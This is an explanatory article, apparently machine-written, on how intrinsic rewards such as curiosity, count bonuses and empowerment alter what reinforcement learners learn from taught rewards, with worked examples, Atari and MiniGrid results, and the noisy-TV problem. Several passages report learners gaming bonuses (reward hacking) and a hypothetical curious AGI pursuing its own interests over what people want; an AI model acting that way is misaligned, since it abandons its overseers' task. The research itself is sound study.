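# How curiosity, empowerment and other built-in rewards change what reinforcement learners learn from human teaching

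## Built-in drives, forms of teaching and where the two meet

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. People decide what the score measures. They may write a formula for it, show the program how to do the task, or judge the program's attempts and have a second program turn those judgements into a score. A score based on what people want in any of these ways is called a *taught reward* here and an *extrinsic reward* in most of the literature.

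Many reinforcement learners also receive an *intrinsic reward*, or drive, which the learner computes from its own experience by a rule its designer built in. The rule may give a bonus for reaching an unfamiliar place or for an observation the learner failed to predict. Designers add these bonuses because a taught reward often arrives too rarely to learn from. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hundreds of steps apart even in optimal play. In games like this, learning algorithms often fail to find a single reward. A bonus keeps the learner exploring until it finds one. But the learner keeps pursuing the bonus alongside the task, and this can change what it learns from the teaching.

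### States, actions and rewards

In the standard picture, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out at length, the learner observes the state *s* of its surroundings and picks an action *a*. The environment returns a new state *s′* and the cycle repeats. Each step also yields a reward *r*. The learner's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, written π. A policy may involve chance, in which case it gives each available action a probability. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

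J(π) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its face value and a reward 300 steps away for 5%. At γ = 0.999, the reward 300 steps away counts for 74%. The *value* of a state is the discounted total reward the learner can expect from that state on, and most algorithms estimate it as they run.

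The environment determines the states and how actions change them. The designer chooses the reward, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and it defines the learner's entire task. Any intention the designer leaves out of the reward has no effect on training.

### Four forms of teaching

The most direct way to teach is to write the reward by hand. Yu and colleagues give the example of a simulated walking robot whose reward formula combines rewards for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for effort. If such a formula is wrong, the learner may earn a high reward in a way its designer did not intend, which is called *reward hacking*. A simpler formula is easier to get right but harder to learn from. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses a nine-room maze from the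 game Doom, in which the learner receives a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else. From the farthest room, even the best policy needs about 350 steps to reach the vest.

A *demonstration* is a recorded or live example of a teacher doing the task. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates demonstrations that include the teacher's actions from those that show only the movements, as when a robot watches a person. The learner can copy the behaviour directly or infer a reward that would explain it, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. One common version assumes that the probability of a teacher following a course of action is proportional to exp(R), where R is the total reward along it. One extra unit of reward then makes a course about 2.7 times as likely. Yu and colleagues warn that the problem has no unique answer,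 since many rewards explain the same behaviour.

With *evaluative feedback*, a person scores what the learner did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from 1 to 10 to train a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements to predict how good a behaviour is. Training brings the model's predicted rewards, summed over a stretch of behaviour, as close as possible to the rating. The raters in the experiments were simulated, with scores computed from the real task reward.

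Absolute scores are hard to give consistently. Comparisons are easier, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made them the basis of a method that later spread to language models. A person watches two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. This request is a *preference query*. The reward model then has to account for the answers, and it does so through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

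P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the first and second clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the formula gives e² / (e² + e¹), or a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

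The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so 12 and 11 also give 73%. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the learned reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled it to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on it. It is also uncertain whether people judge clips by summed reward. Yu and colleagues describe an alternative formula that uses regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. It may predict human choices better, but Bradley–Terry is still the usual formula.

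The method takes little human time. On simulated robots, it needed about 700 comparisons, each taking three to five seconds. Three processes run at once: the policy trains on the current reward model, software picks pairs of clips of the policy's recent behavior for people to compare, and the reward model trains on their answers. In language-model training, people compare pairs of written replies instead of clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward model then replaces the environment as the source of reward.

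### Seven kinds of intrinsic reward

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained a simulated fruit fly on 20 different intrinsic rewards, one at a time and with no taught reward. They sort the 20 into curiosity, entropy and competency, and note that the boundaries between these categories are loose. Seven formulas, some of them closely related, are enough to follow most of the work on drives and teaching.

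The simplest rule counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the learner has been in state *s*, the bonus is

1 / √N(s)

which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. It steers the learner towards places it has seldom been. Counting breaks down when the states are images, because hardly any image recurs exactly, and *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore substitutes a *pseudo-count*. A statistical model gives the image a probability ρ, trains on it once more, and gives it a slightly higher probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is roughly ρ / (ρ′ − ρ). If the probability goes from 0.010 to 0.011, the image counts as seen about ten times, even if the learner has only met images like it. The square root matters too. The same paper cites a proof that no bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because it explores too little.

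A *prediction-error* bonus needs a model of the world, that is, a network that takes the current state and action and predicts the next state. The bonus is high wherever the prediction fails. Pathak and colleagues saw the trouble with doing this on raw pixels. Leaves moving in a breeze would stay unpredictable for ever and keep attracting the learner, although they have no bearing on anything it does. Their *intrinsic curiosity module* gets round this in steps. One network compresses each image into a list of features, φ. An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and has to guess which action came between them. Only things connected with the action help that guess, so training gives the features no reason to encode the leaves. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the bonus:

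(η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂ is the prediction and η is a scaling constant. The module steers the learner towards actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. If unlearnable randomness still reaches the features, the learner keeps receiving the bonus indefinitely, which is known as the *noisy TV* problem.

*Random network distillation* drops the model of the world. Burda and colleagues fill a network f with random weights, freeze it, and train a second network f̂ to reproduce its output on every observation *x* that the learner meets. The bonus is

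‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network does well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on others, so its error steers the learner towards the unfamiliar. The frozen network can compute anything, provided it always gives the same output for the same input and the second network has the capacity to copy it. A prediction can fail because of too little data, a random outcome, information the model lacks or poor training. This design removes randomness and missing information as causes. As a check, Burda and colleagues trained the second network on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of that digit it trained on, the lower its error on new images of it.

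*Information gain* measures learning more directly. The learner holds a probability distribution over the parameters θ of its world model and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The bonus is the distance between the new beliefs and the old:

D_KL [ p(θ | history, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | history) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far an observation moves the learner's beliefs, in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. If the learner considers two accounts of how a lever works equally likely, and one pull shows which is right, it gains one bit. It gains nothing from tossing a coin it already knows to be fair, however often it guesses wrong. The drive thus steers the learner towards observations that change its beliefs. For neural networks the exact update is intractable, so *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates it with a network that keeps a mean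 and a spread for every weight. *Ensemble disagreement* is a simpler substitute. Kutscher and colleagues train five world models on different resamplings of the same data and use the variance of their predictions as the bonus, reasoning that separately trained models agree where the data are sufficient to determine the answer.

*Learning progress* is the rate at which predictions or skills improve. One way to compute it is to keep an older copy of the world model and compare the two:

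error of the old model − error of the current model

If the old copy's error is 0.5 and the current one's is 0.3, the bonus is 0.2. The bonus is zero on television static, where both errors stay equally high, and on anything the learner has already mastered. So the drive steers the learner towards what it can learn now and away from what is trivial or too complicated. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) compares this pattern with how infants develop. The bonus turns negative when predictions get worse. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards on prediction targets that drift over time and found that rewarding improvement could mislead the learner there. Rewarding the amount of change in the learner's estimates worked better, provided each predictor slowed its own updates when it was not making progress.

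Their survey traces both the error bonus and the bonus for reducing error to papers Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues brought learning progress into robotics in 2007 with a robot dog. According to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022), the robot moved on to learning in progressively harder situations.

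*State entropy* does not involve prediction at all. The quantity to maximise is

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of its time that the learner spends in state *s*. H is largest when visits spread evenly, so the drive steers the learner towards covering everything. In practice the algorithm stores a few thousand recent states as points in a feature space and uses the distance from the current state to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, often as log(1 + distance). A state far from all the others earns the most. Even a random, untrained network will do for the features.

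*Empowerment*, finally, is the amount of influence that an agent's actions can have on what it later observes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives the definition as

E = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

where A is the sequence of actions from now on, O is the observation at the end of it, and I is their mutual information: the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum runs over all the ways of choosing the actions. Empowerment is zero where nothing the agent does makes a difference, and it grows with the number of distinct outcomes that the agent can reliably bring about. Kiefer's gloss is that such agents "keep their options open". Many implementations leave out the maximum and measure the information under the current policy, which is how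 much influence the learner does exert, as opposed to how much it could. Skill-discovery methods apply the same measure to whole policies and reward the learner for behaving in ways that a second network can tell apart.

Empowerment can keep rewarding a learner after curiosity has faded, which matters for teaching. Curiosity rewards based on information gain shrink as the learner gets to know its surroundings, and Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such bonuses converge to zero. Empowerment depends on the situation, so a place with many exits is worth as much on the thousandth visit as on the first.

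### Adding the two rewards

Nearly all of this work combines the two rewards in the same way:

total reward = taught reward + β × intrinsic reward

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) multiplies the intrinsic reward by a *bonus weight* β greater than zero and adds it to the game's reward. Yu and colleagues instead give the intrinsic reward a weight λ and the taught reward 1 − λ. The two forms are equivalent because multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, λ = 0.2 corresponds to β = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Some designers reduce β during training.

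The effect of β depends on the scales of the two rewards. Prediction errors can differ greatly between environments and over the course of a run, so Burda and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much its discounted totals vary. A reward model's scale also shifts as new judgements come in, so a β tuned against a hand-written reward may not suit a learned one.

Burda and colleagues estimate a separate value for each of the two rewards and add the estimates, so each reward can have its own discount factor and its own rule for what happens when a game ends. Counting the bonus across games encourages exploration, because a risky jump towards an unseen room may end the current game but still leaves later discoveries to be made. Doing the same with the taught reward could lead the learner to collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

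### Where a drive meets teaching

A drive can affect teaching at four points: the objective, the experience the learner collects, the help it requests and the behaviour that people judge.

Adding the bonus to the taught reward changes the objective. When β is above zero, training favors the policy with the highest sum of the two, which may not be the policy that performs best at the task. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus may bias the learner away from the optimal solution, and they recommend bonuses that fade on their own.

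Designers usually add a built-in drive to change what a learner experiences. A learner can find out about a taught reward only in places it visits, and the drive strongly influences where it goes. Linke and colleagues call this sculpting the stream of experience. Burda and colleagues trained learners on Montezuma's Revenge with only a novelty bonus and no access to the score. The learners consistently found more than half of the rooms, 21 of them in one run, and four of five runs in the best setting reached a top score of 6,700, because picking up keys opens doors to new rooms. But the scores did not stay high, because the learners had no reason to keep performing those interactions once they had become repetitive.

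A learner can request help when it has some control over what it asks. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This again uses ensemble disagreement, but the uncertainty is about what people want rather than how the world works. The method was crude, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing queries at random. Metz and colleagues mention that the learner might also choose which type of feedback to request.

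In preference learning, people judge clips of the learner's own recent activity, so a built-in drive that changes this activity also changes what they judge. The reward model gets many judgements about whatever the drive's bonus makes frequent and none about things the learner never does. A person watching a two-second clip also cannot tell whether the learner was attempting the task or collecting its bonus.

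Not all four effects apply to every form of teaching. A hand-written reward involves no questions and no judges, so a drive can affect learning from it only through the objective and the experience. Demonstrations recorded in advance do not depend on what the learner does, but what it learns from them may. All four effects can apply to ratings and preferences, which people give while the learner is still training.

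## How an added bonus changes which behaviour is best

Suppose a learner chooses between two places at every step. Place A gives a taught reward of 1 per visit, and place B gives none. The designer has added a count bonus of β/√n for the *n*th visit to a place. The learner has visited A so often that A's bonus is almost zero, while B is new. The best policy for the taught task is to go to A every time.

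With β = 5, the first visit to B yields a reward of 5, the fourth 2.5 and the 16th 1.25. The 24th yields 1.02, slightly more than A, and the 25th yields exactly 1, the same as A. So the learner prefers B for 24 visits, is indifferent at the 25th, and then returns to A permanently.

The learning has worked correctly here. The bonus at B only ever falls, so taking the larger reward at each step is also the best long-run plan, and a perfect learner given every reward in advance would do the same. The 24 visits to B earn about 42 in bonuses and give up 24 in taught reward. The learner maximises the sum of bonus and taught reward, which defines a new task whose best policy begins at B.

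If a constant bonus of 0.4β per visit replaces the count bonus, a learner with β = 5 gets 2 on every visit to B and never goes back to A. The best behaviour changes from always staying at A to always staying at B as β rises past 2.5, where the bonus equals A's reward.

With a discount factor of 0.99, going to A for ever is worth 100 in taught reward. The count bonus delays this with a 24-visit detour, which lowers the taught reward to about 79. The constant bonus replaces the taught task, so the taught reward falls to zero.

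A delay can still be long. The learner stays at B as long as n is below β², which means 99 visits at β = 10 and 2,499 at β = 50. Doubling β roughly quadruples the detour. Each additional place like B adds another detour, so a hundred such places at β = 5 would keep the learner away from A for 2,400 visits.

Caron and colleagues describe the same trade-off as a constraint. Maximising the weighted sum is equivalent to maximising the taught reward while requiring the learner to collect some minimum amount of intrinsic reward. In this form, the bonus weight sets how much the learner must explore. That requirement is sensible when the learner knows little, but a persistent bonus keeps it in place after there is nothing useful left to find.

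### Drives that fade and drives that persist

Count and information-gain bonuses fade, and ensemble-disagreement bonuses should shrink too as the models converge on the same predictions. Empowerment bonuses persist, as do bonuses for *policy entropy*, which reward the learner for keeping its choice of actions random. Prediction-error bonuses can fade or persist, depending on whether unlearnable noise reaches the model.

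Some designers want a bonus that does not diminish during training. One example is *RIDE*, a method for mazes generated afresh for each attempt, which rewards actions that greatly change the learner's internal representation of its situation. It uses this reward because a learner in these mazes is unlikely to meet the same state twice, so visit counts carry little information.

Whether a bonus fades depends on the world as well as on the formula. If almost every state is new, a count bonus stays near its starting value however long training lasts. A reward for learning has a similar weakness in a world that changes. It never runs out with the drifting targets that Linke and colleagues used, because there is always more to learn.

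Faster fading shortens the detour but leads to too little exploration. If B gave 5/n instead of 5/√n, the learner would leave after four visits. Training may also end before the bonus has faded enough to change the learner's choice. If the designer stops training the two-place learner after its twentieth visit to B and puts it to use, it will keep choosing B.

### Atari scores with and without a bonus

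Researchers usually test bonuses on games where a learner without one fails. Those games are poor tests of whether a bonus does harm, because there is no good performance to lose. Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore included easier games in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They trained one learning algorithm, Rainbow, with different exploration methods for 200 million frames each. They compared three bonuses (pseudo-counts, the intrinsic curiosity module and random network distillation) with *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the learner acts at random a small fraction of the time.

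On Montezuma's Revenge, averaged over five runs, ε-greedy did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points and pseudo-counts reached 5,000. On five of six other games considered hard to explore, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy. On the sixth, Gravitar, ε-greedy did much better.

Taïga and colleagues then tested the methods on five more games, four of them easy to explore. Pseudo-counts, the best method on Montezuma's Revenge, did worse than ε-greedy on every game except Seaquest. The other two bonuses only matched ε-greedy. NoisyNets, which explores by adding randomness to the network's weights instead of changing the reward, matched and sometimes beat ε-greedy. This fits the idea that changing the reward hurt performance.

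Taïga and colleagues tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and kept the same settings for the other games. A weight β that suits a game with almost no rewards may be far too large for one that gives rewards constantly, so some of the loss may come from a badly chosen β rather than from bonuses as such. Designers still risk the same loss in practice, because they don't know the right β for a new task either.

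*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested a prediction-error bonus on 14 Atari games. The bonus often sped up learning, but it lowered the score on Q\*bert. That game changed so dramatically during play that the predictive model could not adapt quickly, and almost every state then earned nearly the same bonus. An equal bonus in every state would leave the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends, because every policy would collect the same extra amount. But in a game that can end, it rewards the learner for staying alive, whether or not it scores.

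### Behaviour in small mazes

Because scores don't show what a learner did differently, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) examined behaviour directly in *Minding Motivation*. They used MiniGrid, a set of simple maze tasks in which the learner sees only a small patch of the map and receives a reward at the end if it succeeds, with less reward for taking longer. They chose mostly maps that a learner can solve without a bonus, so that they could compare against ordinary behaviour. On each of five maps, they trained ten learners per method, with no bonus, a count bonus, a policy-entropy bonus or the intrinsic curiosity module. They tuned β separately for each map and method, trying values from 1 down to 0.000001.

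The bonuses helped on some maps. In DoorKey-8x8, the learner must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Two of the ten learners without a bonus never learned to do this, which pulled the group's average reward down to 0.78. Learners with a count or curiosity bonus reached about 0.95, and did so sooner. On a much larger version of the map, only the count bonus worked, in four runs out of ten.

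In FourRooms, where the learner and the goal start at random positions in four connected rooms, all three bonuses instead lowered the average reward. Maps of where the learners spent their time suggest why. The learners with an entropy bonus mostly stayed in the starting room early in training and later searched too much within each room. The curious learners lingered in the starting room and the rooms next to it, and seldom found the room with the goal. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the bonus distracts the learner from the task.

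The same thing happened to a lesser degree on Empty-16x16, a bare room with the goal always in one corner. The learners with bonuses covered more of the room than the others, but mostly late in training, when they had already found a good route and no longer needed to explore.

To put a number on the change, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues compared how often each trained learner occupied each square with how often the learner without a bonus did. They added up the differences and divided by the number of steps:

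divergence = (1/N) Σ |S(i,j) − S′(i,j)|

Here S and S′ are the two learners' visit counts for the square in column *i* and row *j*, and N is 5,000 steps. The result ranges from 0, for identical visit counts, to 2, for learners that never visit the same square. Half the result is the fraction of time that one learner would have to spend on different squares to match the other.

| Bonus | DoorKey-8x8 | Empty-16x16 | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors-8x8 |
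|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Policy entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

At face value, these changes are large. The count bonus in FourRooms moved the learner elsewhere 31% of the time. In RedBlueDoors, where the learner must open a red door and then a blue one, the entropy bonus did so about half the time.

But the largest divergence in the table, in RedBlueDoors, is the least likely to be an effect of the entropy bonus, which had a weight of only 0.000001. The entropy of a choice among MiniGrid's few actions is below 2, so a thousand steps of perfectly random behaviour would earn less than 0.002, against a taught reward close to 1 for success. A bonus that small can hardly change which policy is best. Two training runs probably end up with different habits anyway, and two of the ten learners without a bonus failed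 on this map. The study doesn't report the divergence between two learners trained without a bonus, which is needed to separate the bonus's effect from ordinary variation. The drop in reward in FourRooms is better evidence of an effect than the divergences are.

On several maps, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues judged the routes of learners with a bonus to be closer to ideal than those of learners without one. They conclude that the side effects of bonuses may be less harmful than the literature suggests. This is compatible with the two-place example. A bonus changes which policy is best for the summed reward, but a learner without one may be far from the best policy for the taught reward. A bonus can help the learner find that policy, and this benefit can outweigh the bias.

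Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, found both effects in one series of mazes. The learner had to pass through two, three, four or six rooms in a row, opening doors between them, and received one reward at the end. Each setting had 50 runs. With two rooms, the learner with the intrinsic curiosity module ended slightly below the learner without a bonus, which found the goal easily and had nothing to gain from exploring. Curiosity clearly helped with three and four rooms, but its advantage almost vanished with six.

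The cause was a habit of turning on the spot. The learner saw only what was in front of it, so each turn revealed something its model could not have predicted, and turning kept earning the bonus. In all four mazes the curious learners turned more and moved forward less than learners with a different bonus, and the gap widened as the mazes grew. The other bonus measured how strongly an observation pushed the model's parameters in directions they were already moving, a sign that the model was still learning. Learners with this bonus avoided the loss in the two-room maze and still solved the six-room one.

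### A drive for influence over objects

The bonuses so far pay for what is new or uncertain. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a simulated robot arm for being in a position to affect an object. Their bonus is

C(s) = I(S′; A | S = s)

where A is the arm's next action, S′ is the object's position one step later, and I is the mutual information between them in the current state *s*. C is zero when the object is out of reach, because knowing the action then gives no information about where the object will be. It is positive when the arm can touch the object. The measure is closely related to empowerment, of which it gives a lower bound, but it concerns one chosen object instead of everything the learner observes.

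With no taught reward, the arm learned within 2,000 attempts to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. Holding is a good policy for this drive because the arm can keep influencing the object for as long as it grips it. The taught task was to carry the object to a target position, so the arm had already learned most of it.

Seitzer and colleagues then added the bonus to the task reward at several weights β, with ten runs each. At a well-chosen weight, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster than without the bonus. They warn that too high a weight lets the bonus dominate the task reward. Like the constant bonus at place B, the bonus for influence over an object doesn't wear off with practice. When β is below the tipping point, the bonus leads the learner to the object and the task reward determines what it learns to do there. When β is above it, keeping hold of the object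 can earn more reward than delivering it.

### Whether a designer can switch the drive off later

Steven Byrnes argues that designers of very capable systems may not be able to leave out the curiosity drive, even if they worry about these effects. In *Two subsystems*, a post in the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on the same principles as the human brain. A large part of such a system learns everything from scratch, and a small built-in part sends it rewards. At first, the learning part doesn't know enough about the world or itself to work out that exploring would be useful, so something built in has to push it to explore. Byrnes therefore lists a curiosity drive among the things that general intelligence plausibly requires.

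But curiosity alone doesn't make a system pursue what people care about. Byrnes imagines one that ignores people and looks for ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in a mathematical puzzle it runs internally. People would have to add other rewards to direct it toward the things they care about, and those rewards would then compete with the curiosity that made it capable. The two-place example shows how the two kinds of reward can conflict, but not how strong the conflict would be in such a system.

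Byrnes suggests keeping the drive while the learner needs it and reducing β afterwards. A knowledgeable system trying to invent a better solar cell would look for new information because experience has taught it that information helps with inventing things, so it would no longer need a reward for curiosity itself. Blad and colleagues also recommend lowering β as training proceeds.

Setting β to zero restores the taught objective but doesn't by itself restore the behaviour. Suppose the designer removes the constant bonus from the learner that has settled at B, where it estimates a reward of 2 per visit. If the learner still estimates A's reward at 1 and moves its estimate for B a tenth of the way towards each new result, the estimate for B drops below 1 after seven more visits and the learner goes back to A.

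Many algorithms have no such memory. They adjust action probabilities based on what the current policy has just experienced. If the drive has pushed the probability of choosing A down to one in a thousand, the learner will make a thousand choices, on average, before it sees A's reward again. Until then, every visit to B gives zero reward, and nothing in the learner's experience favours a change. The problem is much worse in longer tasks. If success takes ten correct choices in a row and the policy makes each one 10% of the time, the chance of success on a single attempt is one in ten billion. A policy formed under the drive can therefore persist after the drive is gone, because the policy determines which rewards the learner discovers.

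Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) ran something close to a test of this in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. One of their drives was DIAYN, a skill-discovery method. Because DIAYN's reward can conflict with the task, they trained the learner for 25 million frames on the drive alone, and then trained the same network for 15 million on the taught reward alone. On average, it did worse than a learner that started from random weights and never had the drive.

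They suggest that the skills were easy to tell apart but not useful. The learners tended to stay in corners and other recognisable spots, and such skills transfer badly to fetching keys and opening doors. The result is limited as evidence about curiosity, because the learner without the drive had all 40 million frames for the task, and because a reward for distinct skills is not a reward for novelty. It does show that removing a drive completely can still leave a learner worse off than if it had never had one. The outcome should depend on the habits left behind. A robot arm that has learned to grip and lift would have a better start on most tasks than a learner that has learned to sit in a corner.

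Built-in rewards that fade gradually seem to cause less trouble, since the taught reward can reshape the policy while the learner is still exploring. Kayal and colleagues trained learners with a count bonus for 40 million frames, and the learners' choices quickly became less random as the bonus shrank. When the learners could read the maze as a grid of symbols, the count bonus gave the best results on every map, including FourRooms, where Villalobos-Arias and colleagues had found a small loss. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues trained for only about 2 million frames (1,000 rounds of 16 parallel games, with 128 frames each). If the bonus only delays learning, the longer training would explain the difference. However, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment by Kayal and colleagues may have used a single fixed layout per run, which would also make the task easier.

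A delay is plausible given the size of the bonus. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues gave the count bonus a weight of 1 in FourRooms. At that weight, the formula still gives 0.01 per step for a state the learner has met 10,000 times, so thirty extra steps through such states add 0.3, compared with a total taught reward of about 1 for an attempt.

Even when a system's curiosity reward has been successfully switched off, this is hard to confirm by watching its behaviour. If Byrnes is right, a capable system will keep seeking information because it is useful for its task, and a system with a leftover habit of exploring would look much the same. An observer could tell them apart only where new information has no bearing on the task, because only the system with the habit would keep exploring there.

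## The noisy-TV problem: rewards for surprise that never run out

Suppose a learner with a prediction-error bonus finds a television whose screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random at every step. The learner's world model trains to minimize squared error, and the best it can do is predict 0.5 every time. Each prediction misses by 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. The learner receives that error as a reward at every step, and further training doesn't lower it.

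Suppose there is also a corridor that the model can learn. The model's error there, and so the bonus, is 1 on the first visit and halves on each later one. The third visit gives 0.25, as much as a step in front of the television, and the fourth only 0.125. The corridor's total bonus can never exceed 2, which the television gives every eight steps. A learner that maximises the bonus therefore leaves the corridor after three visits and spends the rest of its time in front of the television. In the earlier example with places A and B, noise would make the fading bonus constant.

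In the long run, the average bonus for a random event depends on how the designer measures prediction error. If the bonus is the squared error, the average is the variance of the outcome. If the bonus is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened, the average is the entropy of the outcome, and the learner seeks out the most random transition it can find.

A learner rewarded for surprise can also get stuck on something that isn't random, if its model can't predict it. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. Physics determines where each key ends up, but the model can't predict it, so the arm may keep playing with the keys and never try another object.

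### Fifty-four environments and a television

The noisy TV began as a thought experiment. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) first tested how well learners do with curiosity alone, then built a real noisy TV. They used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated physics tasks and two mazes. In the main experiments, the learners received no taught reward, only a curiosity reward based on the error of a model that predicted features of the next image. They also weren't told when a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score.

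Curious learners still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used the inverse-model features of the intrinsic curiosity module, and in 70% when they used features from a frozen random network. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious learners controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

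Breakout shows why rewarding curiosity can also raise a game's score, even when the learner never receives the score. Each brick that the ball knocks out earns points and leaves a more irregular wall, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the model already predicts well. The learner therefore finds more surprises by hitting bricks and staying alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and score often go together. This is a property of games designed for people, and not all of those games have it. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious learners could do worse than random play.

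Burda and colleagues then tested curiosity together with a taught reward. The learner started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. It never found the goal with the taught reward alone, but with curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

Finally, they put a television in the maze and gave the learner an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-model and random features, though in some of the longer runs the learner eventually reached the goal consistently. This is probably because, after reaching the goal a few times by chance, the learner has a taught reward that can draw it away from the television. Until then it has only the bonus, and the television makes the first success take much longer.

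### Keeping noise away from the predictor

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a standard formula to explain what a repair has to achieve:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is randomness in the outcome, and bias is error from the model's limits. Variance is error from having seen too little data, so it is the part exploration can reduce. A good bonus would reward variance alone, but the learner observes only the total error.

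Inverse-model features are meant to exclude noise by leaving out what the learner can't affect. They fail when the learner has a remote control for the TV. If pressing a button changes the channel, a sudden change of picture is good evidence that the learner pressed it. The inverse model can use that evidence to infer the action, so training favors features that encode what is on the screen. The forward model then has to predict the next channel, which it can't do.

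The Atari game Bank Heist contains an unintended trap of this kind. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and returns. The player can also drop dynamite, which explodes at times the model can't predict. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes published videos in which a curious learner with inverse-model features kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite.

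Random network distillation removes the randomness from the prediction target, but a screen full of static almost never shows the same image twice, so the predictor network keeps receiving images it hasn't trained on. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid mazes by making one otherwise useless action fill about half of the next observation with random values. Random network distillation explored well without this noise but poorly with it. They found the same weakness in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs.

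### Separating noise from ignorance

Ensemble disagreement directly measures the variance among several models' predictions. With the black-and-white television, each of five models learns to predict 0.5 and still has a squared error of 0.25, but the models agree, so the bonus falls to zero. Pathak and colleagues proposed the method for this reason.

The bonus falls only once every model has converged on the average, which takes longer when the noise is more varied. In experiments by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, an ensemble handled the random values in MiniGrid but did not reliably handle the random photographs in the video games. It did considerably worse in Super Mario Bros. when uniform static replaced the photographs. Training several models also takes more computation than training one.

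*Aleatoric mapping agents*, the method Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose, estimate the noise and subtract it. The word "aleatoric" refers to uncertainty that more data cannot remove. The network predicts both the next state and how far the outcome will vary around that prediction, and the bonus is

‖s′ − ŝ′‖² − η × predicted variance

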